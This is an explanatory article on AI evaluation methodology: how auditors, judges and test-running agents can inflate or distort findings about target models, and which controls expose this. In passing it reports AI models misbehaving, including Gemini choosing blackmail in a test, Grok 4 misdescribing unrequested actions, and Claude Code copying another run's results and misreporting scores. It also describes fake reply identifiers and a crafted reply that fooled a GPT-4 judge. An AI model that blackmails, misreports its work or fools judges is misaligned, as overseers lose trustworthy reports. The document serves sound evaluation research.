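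When a language model wrote half a million questions from a simple prompt, a chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them. Researchers then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot hadn't changed. By then 78% of the questions contained the same word, so the higher rate mostly reflects how the chatbot handled one theme.

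The classifier could also be wrong, and Perez and colleagues advised using an inaccurate one only to find candidates for further checking. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the target was asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. It replied politely that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic.

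Current tools stage whole conversations. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops, starts from a short instruction called a *seed*, which might describe a user who wants encouragement for a reckless plan. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), the user's messages and the results of any tools the target calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach, and the target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions.

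*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name, a companion to Petri. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. Models study a description of the behaviour, invent scenarios, play the users and tools, and score the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

To validate Bloom, the researchers planted ten quirks, such as flattery, by describing each one in a Claude model's system prompt. They hid this prompt from the auditor and the judge, and ran the same evaluation on the unmodified model. Bloom distinguished the quirky model from the unmodified one on nine quirks. On the tenth, self-promotion, the unmodified model promoted itself about as much as the quirky one.

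This is good evidence that Bloom's scores depend on the target, since an auditor that was producing the findings itself would have done so for both models. It doesn't show that the rates are accurate. In Bloom's summary, 40% of an unmodified model's conversations reached a concerning level of emotional bonding, and there was no independent figure to check that against.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on Petri with eight Norwegian safety scenarios. They compared small Qwen models with altered copies that no longer refused harmful requests. Petri's overall rating of concerning behaviour separated the two almost perfectly. But 13 of the 38 dimensions never registered anything, and the score for admirable behaviour seemed to depend at least as much on the judge as on the target.

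### How the evaluator can supply the finding

The simplest error is to attribute the auditor's words to the target. Suppose the retailer tests whether its small model is rude. The auditor, playing a customer, insults the lamp's designer, and the small model apologises for the trouble and offers a refund. A judge that rates the whole conversation for rudeness may give it a high score, although the only insult came from the auditor.

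In Perez and colleagues' results, the classifier may have flagged some replies because the questions were offensive. It read each question along with the reply, and up to 19% of the questions from the trained questioners were offensive, compared with 2.3% from the simple prompt. But every method also drew offensive replies with inoffensive questions, so this error can't explain the whole finding.

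Some interfaces let an auditor write the beginning of the target's reply. The judge may then object to a sentence that the auditor wrote, although it appears in the target's turn. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists this option as off by default because many leading models no longer support it.

The auditor can also script the situation so fully that the target only continues it. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the small model gives reckless discounts. The auditor writes a system prompt that allows any discount a manager approves, fakes a message from the shop's software approving 90% off, and then, as the customer, asks for confirmation. The small model confirms the discount, and the judge records it as reckless. The small model wrote the confirmation, but the auditor had made every decision. The failure would have been the small model's own if the system prompt had capped discounts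 at 10% and the customer had talked the model into 90%.

Anthropic found something like this when it used Petri to study whistleblowing. The targets, working as agents in fictional organisations, came across evidence of wrongdoing. Some tried to report it even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. In a follow-up with seven models, every model's whistleblowing score fell to or near its lowest level without the instructions that gave the target freedom to act.

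Scripting is legitimate if the report discloses it. One of Bloom's benchmarks explicitly tells the target to sabotage a task, because it measures whether the model can and will do so on request. A reader who sees only a chart labelled "sabotage" could easily mistake it for a measure of the model's own inclinations.

A judge can also infer an intention that the target never expressed. Suppose the shop's software gives Thursday as the delivery date for a lamp, and the small model tells the customer Tuesday. The judge writes that the model lied to keep the sale. The wrong date should count as an error, but nothing in the conversation shows why the model gave it.

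Petri's dimensions make this kind of judgement hard to avoid. *Scorer*, a page of the tool's documentation, defines many of them to count only what the target does "at its own initiative", and the deception dimension requires the target to deceive its user intentionally. This wording helps protect the target from blame for the auditor's script, but the judge then has to decide what the target's motive was.

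A contradiction within the transcript is better evidence than a single false statement. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports, from researchers' reading of the transcripts, that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. A judge can point to both the action and the false account, even if the motive remains uncertain.

### Changing the auditor

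Gautam and colleagues used their own tool, SimpleAudit, to measure how much the auditor matters. The targets were Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. The auditors and judges were Qwen models with up to 122 billion, and the researchers later added GPT-5. The table shows how strongly each choice affected the safety score, measured by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. This statistic compares the variation linked to one choice with the variation that none of the choices explains, so the values in a column needn't add up to 1.

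| Choice | Qwen auditors and judges | GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The target model affected the safety scores most, but the auditor's effect was fairly close in size when GPT-5 was included. Stronger auditors gave the unaltered models lower scores, and with GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between these models nearly disappeared. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend an auditor whose ability matches that of the targets.

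This result could mean that GPT-5 found real weaknesses that all the small models share, or that it built situations in which almost any model would get a low score. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but we might be able to from the transcripts.

In the same researchers' test of Petri, the choice of auditor had little effect on the rating of concerning behaviour. But the test compared only two auditors, both Qwen models, so it can't show what effect a much stronger auditor would have.

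A generally stronger model isn't always a more effective auditor. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same scenarios with targets that had planted quirks. One quirk was to become more cheerful as the conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the model with this quirk scored only about one point above the normal model, compared with about six points when the other auditors ran them. A tester using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely there.

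Even the evaluator's settings can change a ranking. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured themselves when they were supposed to be neutral, then varied how much the evaluator reasoned. Agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three shifted considerably.

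Comparisons between separate studies are even less reliable, because the auditor, the scenarios and the judge may all differ. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on success rates that are not meaningfully comparable.

### Changing the judge

A weak judge misses serious failures. Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5's verdicts as the reference and counted how often another judge passed a case, or rated it low severity, when GPT-5 had rated it high or critical. The smallest Qwen judge did this in 44% of such cases and the two largest in about 10%. When GPT-5 judged the same transcripts again, it disagreed with its own earlier verdict to this degree in 4% of cases.

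The choice of judge mattered less for comparisons between targets, because much of the disagreement between judges was about how severe a failure was. If one judge is stricter than another by a similar amount for every target, the differences between targets stay about the same.

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand to compare Bloom's judges with people. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, compared with 0.75 for Sonnet 4.5's. The researchers had refined the prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which gave the models an advantage. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores on repeated readings, while the Claude models' scores hardly varied.

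### When the scenario looks contrived

Google DeepMind found that the rate at which its Gemini models misbehave in tests can't be taken as a minimum for real use. It would be a minimum if the models noticed the test and behaved better than they would in real use, which is what testers usually worry about.

The researchers ran Gemini through three public sets of scenarios. Some put a task in conflict with ethical rules, others offered a way to cheat at a guessing game, and one gave an AI agent material to blackmail the person about to delete it. A judge read Gemini's full reasoning and noted whether Gemini thought the situation was artificial and, if so, what it thought the situation was.

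Gemini behaved unethically about as often when it clearly recognised that the scenario was contrived as it did overall. But it behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle to solve or a simulation to play along with. In the blackmail scenario, it sometimes reasoned that the details were a classic puzzle setup with blackmail as the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved as intended in the same scenarios.

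The rate of bad behaviour in such a test may be higher or lower than in real use. The evidence is a correlation, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that reading the test as a puzzle caused the bad behaviour. That reading doesn't fully excuse Gemini's behaviour, because a real situation may also look like a puzzle.

Making scenarios more realistic has changed measured misbehaviour less than might be expected. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47.3%, but rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets. Several models took less unrequested action, probably because the new scenarios made opportunities for it less obvious and some models missed them.

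Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well an audit passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and how often targets cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly. This is reassuring about the targets and behaviours tested, but it doesn't rule out an effect like the one in Gemini.

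### Why testers want a strong auditor

Matching the auditor to the targets helps with comparisons, but it may leave rare faults undiscovered. If a fault appears once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a tester who reads 1,000 of them has less than a one in ten chance of seeing it. An auditor that can work out where the fault is likely to be may find it in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that its agents uncovered hidden goals in test models, which a random sample of conversations could easily have missed.

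A failure that recurs under the same conditions is also real, whoever wrote the prompt. If a strong model can talk the small model into a 90% discount, the retailer still has a problem, because a determined customer might do the same. Anthropic similarly says of Petri that individual cases of concerning behaviour deserve investigation whatever the average scores are.

The argument applies only if the target produced the failure itself, so it doesn't cover the polite reply about the turnip. The conditions must also be possible in practice. A customer can write persuasive messages but can't normally forge a manager's approval in the shop's software. If the failure depends on that forged approval, the retailer learns something about what would happen if its software were compromised, but little about ordinary customers.

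### Possible failures and frequent ones

One reproducible transcript is enough to show that a failure is possible, but it gives almost no information about how often the failure occurs. Perez and colleagues' two rates, 3.7% and over 40%, came from the same chatbot, and neither estimates how often real users would have received an offensive reply.

A model's score can depend on how many times the auditor tries. Suppose the small model gives a bad reply 5% of the time and the auditor makes ten independent attempts. The chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* notes that Petri's judge reads all the branches, including the abandoned ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, the score reflected the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation.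 This is a sensible way to look for failures, but longer searches tend to produce worse scores.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on the number of seeds that could plausibly bring out the behaviour, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". Bloom measures frequency more carefully, but only across scenarios that a model invented to bring out the behaviour. If the small model fails in 20% of those scenarios, and one real conversation in 1,000 resembles them, failures of this kind occur in 0.02% of real conversations. To estimate the overall failure rate, the retailer would also need to know how often the model fails in the other 999.

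A large number of audits can make an estimate look more precise than it is. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of GPT-4.1 by auditing each one 1,500 times, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. Average scores for concerning behaviour ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 out of 10. The audits covered 15 kinds of failure, with 100 seeds for each, and scores within a kind tended to be similar. *Alignment Forecasting* therefore warns against treating the 1,500 results as independent.

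### Keeping the auditor's behaviour out of the score

The judge should score only what the target wrote. It still has to read the auditor's messages, since a reply of "yes, go ahead" can't be interpreted without the question, but the evaluation can require it to cite the target's words for every finding. Petri's judge already cites numbered messages, so a program could check that the target wrote each one. If the auditor can begin the target's replies, the log also has to mark where the auditor's text ends.

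A tester can also run the audit on a dummy target that answers every message with the same polite refusal. This target never does anything harmful, so a high score for harmful behaviour must come from the auditor's messages or the judge. The dummy can't reveal scripting, because it never follows the script, or imagined motives, because it makes no mistakes for the judge to explain. To check for scripting, the tester can remove one element of the script at a time, such as the manager's approval, and see whether the failure remains. A dummy that makes an innocent mistake, such as giving the wrong delivery date, can test for imagined motives by showing whether the judge calls the mistake a lie.

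Finally, the tester should vary the auditor. *Petri 2.0* used two auditors and three judges from different companies, which gave 1,086 scores for each target. Averaging the scores reduces the influence of any one evaluator, but the separate results are more informative. If a failure appears with only one auditor, that auditor may be unusually good at finding it or may be producing the failure itself, so the tester should read the transcripts. Meridian Labs also advises checking whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario before looking at the target's scores.

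## Can the results show which model produced them?

Suppose the retailer suspects that the agent running its test wrote one reply in ten itself. The small model alone gets 40% of the requests right, and the agent would get 95%. If a given reply is correct, the chance that the agent wrote it rises from 10% to only about 21%. If the request is so easy that both models always get it right, the chance stays at 10%.

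A whole test gives more evidence than one reply, but only to someone who already knows how well the small model performs. A score of 0.95 would look suspicious for a model that usually gets 0.40. The retailer is running the test to find out what the small model can do, so it has no usual score to compare with the result.

Two models can also have nearly the same score. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found such services in the code of 187 academic papers. One service claimed to offer GPT-4o-mini, but its answers looked more like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. Their scores differed clearly only on a harder mathematics test, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scored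 3.3%.

### Altered systems that pass the test

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, measured how often an AI system still passes after they changed one of its six parts. These were the model, instructions, tools, documents the system can look up, supporting software and code that edits its output. Each version did 120 synthetic tasks, such as answering factual questions and making decisions about a policy. With three pairs of models and three repeats, this gave 7,560 scored examples, including those from unaltered systems.

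Rule-based scoring accepted 88.6% of the outputs from altered systems, and a GPT-5-nano judge accepted 94.1%. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting such changes. But GPT-5-nano also accepted more outputs from the unaltered systems, 99.7% compared with 97.6% for the rules. The gap in acceptance rates between unaltered and altered systems was 5.6 points for GPT-5-nano, 9.0 for the rules and 10.6 for another judge, Qwen3-8B. GPT-5-nano had the smallest gap, but results from one small model set to minimal reasoning aren't enough to show a trend among stronger judges.

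In the condition closest to substitution, a different model replaced the declared one. For two of the three pairs, every output from the replacement passed the standard rules. In one of these, Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama 3.1 8B and scored 100%, while the declared model had scored 92.8%. In the third pair, a model with 1.5 billion parameters replaced one with 7 billion, and the results partly revealed the change. The smaller model's outputs passed the standard rules 85.6% of the time. They passed stricter rules 38.3% of the time, often failing because the format was wrong.

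The study tested altered deployments, not an evaluator answering for its target. The models were also small, with at most 20 billion parameters. But a tester who has only the outputs faces the same difficulty in both cases. Outputs usually improve when a strong evaluator answers for a weak target, as they did when Qwen replaced Llama, and few testers investigate a good result.

Asking a judge to look for signs of tampering didn't help. When Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to do this, it flagged 54.0% of outputs from unaltered systems and 52.6% of outputs from systems with altered instructions.

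### A limit on tests that use only outputs

Su and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such test can achieve. Let ε be the average difference between the outputs of the two systems. It is 0 if they give every possible answer with the same probability, and 1 if they never give the same answer. Suppose a test examines *N* outputs and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Then

P(alarm if altered) − P(alarm if unaltered) ≤ *N*ε

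A test that guesses at random has a difference of zero, so *N*ε is the most that any test can gain over chance.

For example, suppose the retailer uses multiple-choice questions, and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of answering each one itself. On an average question, the agent's answers differ from the small model's by 0.1 on the same scale. Then ε is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and for 100 answers *N*ε is 0.1. If a test raises a false alarm on 5% of honest runs, it can catch at most 15% of the runs in which the agent helped. A stronger judge can't do better, because it sees the same 100 answers. If ε is zero, no test can distinguish these runs from honest ones, however many answers it uses.

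The limit matters most when answers are short and substitution is rare. Two models seldom write the same long reply, so if the agent wrote a tenth of 200 long replies, ε would be close to 0.1 and *N*ε close to 20. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a limit near 20 rules out nothing. Su and colleagues' proof also gives a number of samples that is always enough for some test to work. For a 5% error rate, that number is about 740 when ε is 0.1 and about 7.4 million when ε is 0.001. But building that test requires knowing which outputs the two systems give at different rates.

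Researchers have therefore looked for questions on which models differ more. *KBF* (2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. *AgentProv* (2026) records which tools a model chooses in many situations, and distinguished the models in all 630 pairs it evaluated. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for services that answer only some requests with a cheaper model, using 200 requests for less than $0.16. Such tests must allow for legitimate differences in settings, which also change the outputs.

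Zhang and colleagues used one of these methods to test 24 endpoints, each a model offered by one of three unofficial services, and 11 failed. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of replacements. A low score did not reliably show that a model had been replaced. The models that all three services sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on medical questions, compared with 83.8% for the official version, but the method identified them as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

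These checks are useful because even an accurate log of calls may name a model that the service didn't run. But they don't show the retailer which model wrote the replies in its results file, because the small model will pass every identity check even if the agent never called it.

### Recording the parts of the system

A tester can check the system itself instead of judging its outputs. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Su and colleagues recorded a hash for each declared part of the system and compared it with the hash of the part actually running. The comparison identified the changed part in every altered system. The limit of *N*ε doesn't apply because the comparison uses no outputs.

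Comparing hashes misses changes to anything that nobody recorded. In one experiment, 33.3% of the outputs changed when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, from 0 to 0.7. In another, 77.5% changed when they added an instruction to the template that formats conversations for the model. Every hash still matched because the list of hashes covered neither the temperature nor the template. The method also flags harmless changes, such as a reworded instruction that leaves every decision the same, so somebody has to review each mismatch.

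The retailer has a more basic problem, because file hashes show only which model was available to answer. If the agent writes 20 missing replies itself, the small model's files don't change and their hashes still match. The retailer also needs evidence that the small model wrote the replies. A tester who reaches the target through a company's API usually can't hash the model anyway and has to rely on the version name the company gives.

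### Linking each reply to a call

Software placed between the agent and the small model can record every request and response in a log, which the agent must not be able to write to. An agent can invent message identifiers and usage statistics, as Qwen3.5 did in its fake Claude reply, so these details are weak evidence when they appear in a file the agent wrote.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to make the records hard to fake. The software that runs a tool call creates a receipt containing the time, an identifier, and hashes of the input and output, and signs it with a secret key that the model never sees. If the model refers to a call that never happened, there is no valid receipt for it. The system caught 94.2% of invented calls in a benchmark, but Basu had inserted these errors on purpose, and real ones may be harder to recognise.

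*Epistemic Guard* (2026) also signs its records outside the agent's process. Its receipts distinguish calls the software rejected before running from calls that ran and failed. In an evaluation, this would help show whether a reply is missing because the target failed or because it never received the question.

Different records reveal different problems:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
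|---|---|---|
| Requests to the target | Items never sent, or test answers placed in the prompt | Replies changed after they arrived |
| Response identifiers | Replies with no matching call | A service that runs another model |
| Token counts | A long reply in the results where the target wrote only a few words | A replacement of similar length |
| Raw replies, stored before grading | Replies that someone rewrote, or answers repaired during extraction | Help given to the target before it replied |
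| The log line behind each reported score | A score taken from another model or run | Mistakes in the original run |

If the retailer's results contain 200 replies but the log has only 180 successful responses, 20 replies need an explanation. Even if the counts match, the agent could have called the small model and discarded its answer, so the retailer should also use a short program to compare the text of each reply with the stored original. That comparison won't catch a judge that credited a step the small model never wrote, but a person can regrade the stored reply to check for this.

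*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a citation and an execution log can each be valid even though the claim attached to them came from a different run. Its receipts therefore tie each claim to its exact source and to the steps that produced it.

### Tracing the reported numbers

The same mix-up can happen in the summary of an evaluation. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers were real results reported as something else. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing operations, but the matching log entry was a time of 1.57 seconds. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the baseline's result as that of the proposed method.

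In the researchers' two samples, a simple search of the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers built a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file, and tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the best-matching entries for each number and asked it to judge the same claims.

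| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 95% of 158 | 19 of 53 |

The two work best together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted in the data not used for tuning, 51 were supported. When the program fails to confirm a number, the number is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a person should check it before anyone accuses the agent of an error. Having code copy each score from the results file into the report, along with the names of the model and the run, can avoid much of this work.

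*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) includes a check on whether the computation took place at all. In this benchmark, agents try to improve on methods from published machine-learning papers. After a run, an inspection agent based on GPT-5 looks for training logs with realistic progress and saved models with plausible sizes and dates. It also traces each reported figure to a file or log line, and checks whether the figure appeared in the tested agent's messages before the evaluation had run. The retailer could use the last check too, since a score that the agent mentions before the small model has replied can't be genuine.

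The inspector gave 46 verdicts, including six on runs that the researchers had prepared as tests, and cost about $0.59 a run on average. It called 15 runs suspicious, and manual review confirmed cheating in all 15, though the inspector may have missed other cases.

Two of the cheating cases in *ResearchGym* show why a matching file isn't enough. In one, Claude Code couldn't generate the data it needed and copied result files from another agent's earlier run. In the other, it tested two versions of a system that matches pictures with text. The first version scored 79.0% at finding text for a picture and 0.1% at finding a picture for text, while the second scored 0.1% and 79.26%. Both high scores came from real evaluations, but the agent reported them as the results of a single method. The inspector checked seven Claude Code runs, called none suspicious and sent six for review, so testers should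 read those runs as well.

### Would the evaluator's explanation reveal it?

Judges often give reasons for their verdicts, but a judge that filled in a missing step may not mention it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found in *The Silent Judge* that judges can leave out something that clearly affected their choice. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added labels about who had written each text or when, then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

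When a label dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs. With the labels swapped, it did so in only 42%. For Gemini, the share fell from 58% to 42%. Attributing one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Neither judge ever mentioned the labels in its explanations, which usually gave reasons such as clarity or completeness.

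This is indirect evidence about substitution, because the study tested labels rather than missing work. The judges were also older models, and the prompt asked for only a brief reason, given after the choice. A judge that had to check each step in writing might reveal more. But a judge that supplied a missing step itself could still write that the answer was complete and well argued, and its explanation would not show the tester that the step was missing.

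Sometimes a judge's explanation shows that it credited missing work, as when Gemini 3 Pro gave a student credit for unwritten algebra in the exam study by Mao and colleagues. Testers can search explanations for such cases, but finding none is not evidence that the target did the work.

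## Which controls show how much of a score the evaluator supplied?

Teachers and therapists faced a similar question about facilitated communication, a method that spread through schools and clinics in the early 1990s. A helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who speaks little or not at all, and the person points to letters on a keyboard. Children with severe intellectual disabilities seemed to write whole sentences this way, and their helpers believed the words were the children's own.

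Researchers couldn't tell who had written the sentences by reading them, so they controlled what each person knew. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) showed pictures of familiar objects to 12 people in an autism programme and to their nine helpers. A participant and their helper sometimes saw the same picture and sometimes different ones. When the pictures differed, the only correct names were for pictures the helper had seen.

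Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tested all 11 children who used the method in two Finnish schools. The pair typed the right answer in 81 of 100 trials when the helper knew it, and in 3 of 190 when the helper didn't. In 72 of those 190 trials, the helper and the child had read different words. The pair typed the helper's word 35 times and the child's twice.

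Supporters of the method object that such tests make people anxious. Saloviita and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the school's own speech therapist run the sessions and having helpers close their eyes instead of sitting behind a screen. Their better answer is that, within the same test, the pairs correctly named everyday objects such as a ball and a toy car 2% of the time when the helper couldn't see them and 83% of the time when the helper could.

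Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues confirmed in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* that later research had not changed the earlier conclusion. In newer variants, the helper holds the letter board instead of the person's hand. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, a forthcoming review found 5,856 studies that mention these variants, but none that adequately tested who writes the messages.

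### Giving the evaluator and the target different information

The same design works for AI evaluations. The tester gives the evaluator and the target different information and checks whose information appears in the output.

For example, the retailer could tell the small model that customers have 11 days to return goods, and tell the agent running the test that they have 23. A customer then asks to return a lamp on day 17. The small model should refuse. If the results file contains a reply that accepts the lamp because 23 days haven't passed, the agent wrote it. Both limits should be unusual, because a model that ignored its instructions might use a common one such as 30 days.

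A *control input* is an item whose true result the tester knows in advance. Five kinds are useful here:

| Control | Stage it tests | Sign of substitution | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target that returns nothing | Running the test, extraction and grading | Any credit at all | Help that needs a partial reply to build on |
| Planted wrong answers | Extraction and grading | Wrong or unfinished answers pass | Errors subtler than the planted ones |
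| A deliberately weakened target | Every stage, including simulated users and tools | The score falls less than it should | Which stage is at fault |
| Altered reference answers | Grading | Verdicts follow the judge's own answer instead of the key | Items on which the judge has no opinion |
| A judge that can't see the question | Grading | Fewer wrong answers pass than before | Judges that mistake the key for the reply |

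All of these can also expose ordinary errors, so a bad result is a reason to read the logs and replies before blaming substitution.

### A target that returns nothing

The easiest control to run is a target that does no work, which should score zero. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks across several services, tested an agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools. The agent passed none of the 397 tasks.

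τ-bench did worse on this check, although a program does its grading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. No evaluator did any work for the agent here. The points came from the design of the tasks.

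The best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction, to three benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge. In one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each reply with a reference model's reply. Replies that only tried to persuade the judge, such as "Pick me!", won less than 1% of the comparisons. A reply designed to confuse the judge won 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

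That result shows that an attacker could fool the judge, not that the judge did the target's work. The later experiments by Zhao and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues are closer to substitution, because their judges accepted blank or nearly blank replies that needed little or no crafting. The set-up may explain the difference. The AlpacaEval judge received a real reply alongside the empty one and had no answer key, while the later judges received an answer key and only the empty reply. Nobody appears to have repeated the crafted attack on the leading judges of late 2026.

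A tester can check the agent that runs an evaluation by secretly replacing the target with a dummy. The dummy should return an error on some calls and an empty reply with a success code on others, since agents have covered up both kinds of failure. Every affected item should appear in the results as missing.

### Planted errors and weakened targets

The tester can measure the false pass rate *f* directly by mixing unmarked wrong answers in with the real replies and counting how many pass. The planted answers should include several kinds of failure, such as wrong decisions and calculations that stop halfway. If the wrong decisions fail but the unfinished calculations pass, the evaluator is probably finishing the calculations itself.

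The tester also needs replies that people have confirmed as correct, because a judge that fails everything will catch every planted error. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) checks for a related problem in judges that compare two answers, using a null test that gives the judge two identical answers and counts how often it prefers one. In the main experiment, a judge passed this test but not a separate test of whether its verdicts were useful.

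Following the planted items all the way to the final score can reveal problems that a test of the judge alone would miss. In the food-ordering system studied in *Catching One in Five*, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the system passed all 220. The system failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule, and it never used the judge's quality scores.

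Deliberately weakening the target tests the whole evaluation at once. Suppose the small model gets 80 of 200 items right, and the tester replaces 40 of those correct replies with wrong ones. True accuracy falls by 20 points, and the score should too. With the error rates from the first section (*f* = 0.30 and *g* = 0.05), the score would fall by only 13 points. If an agent were overwriting one reply in five with its own, the score would fall by 16. A shortfall shows that part of the score doesn't depend on the target, but it doesn't show why.

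The tester can also weaken the target in one specific way, such as by instructing the small model never to ask for an order number. If the model still completes returns that require one, the simulated customer must be volunteering it or the simulated software must be processing the return without it. Gupta and colleagues used the same idea for behaviour when they planted quirks in a model and checked whether Bloom's scores changed. No comparable study of capability scores seems to exist.

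Altering the answer key and hiding the question are mostly follow-up tests that help explain why a judge passes planted errors. Altering the key can also reveal a judge that fails correct answers because they differ from its own.

### Correcting the score

Solving the earlier formula, *s* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*, for *p* gives an estimate of the target's true accuracy:

*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

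With *s* = 0.56, *f* = 0.30 and *g* = 0.05, this gives 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The tester can only estimate *f* and *g*. If 60 of 200 planted failures pass, the estimate of *f* is 0.30, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. The corrected score would be 0.45 at the low end of *f*'s range and 0.34 at the high end. If none of the 200 pass, *f* could still be as high as about 0.015. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted failures.

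In their paper on reporting judge scores, Lee and colleagues give a formula that also accounts for the uncertainty from *g* and from the test itself. For a test of 200 items, with 200 known failures and 200 known correct replies, the corrected score is 0.40 ± 0.12. The raw score is 0.56 ± 0.07, a narrower interval that excludes the true value.

The range widens mainly because dividing by 0.65 magnifies the ordinary sampling error in *s*. In this example, the error rate *f* contributes about ten times as much uncertainty as *g*, so the tester should spend more of the budget on known failures. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten replies of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

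*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a paper were similar. On pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs and calculated ranges that included the uncertainty in both error rates. They stated their main assumption, that those rates were the same across all the pairs.

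### When the correction fails

The correction is accurate only if the evaluator passes planted errors as often as real ones. Suppose it passes 30% of the small model's real errors but only 10% of the planted ones, because the planted ones are cruder. The raw score is still 0.56, but the tester enters *f* = 0.10 and gets a corrected score of 0.54. The true value is 0.40, so the correction removes only 2 of the 16 excess percentage points.

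The correction can also fail if *f* varies from item to item. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer, 10% of failures on easy items and 50% of failures on hard ones. A tester who plants equal numbers of errors in easy and hard items would estimate *f* at 0.30. But if the small model gets 70 of 100 easy items right and only 10 of 100 hard ones, three-quarters of its failures are on hard items, and the judge passes 40% of its failures overall. The raw score is then 0.64, and the corrected score is 0.49, still above the true score of 0.40.

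Real failures from similar models are therefore better controls than invented ones. The safest choice is a sample of the target's replies that people have graded, because it contains the target's mistakes in their actual proportions.

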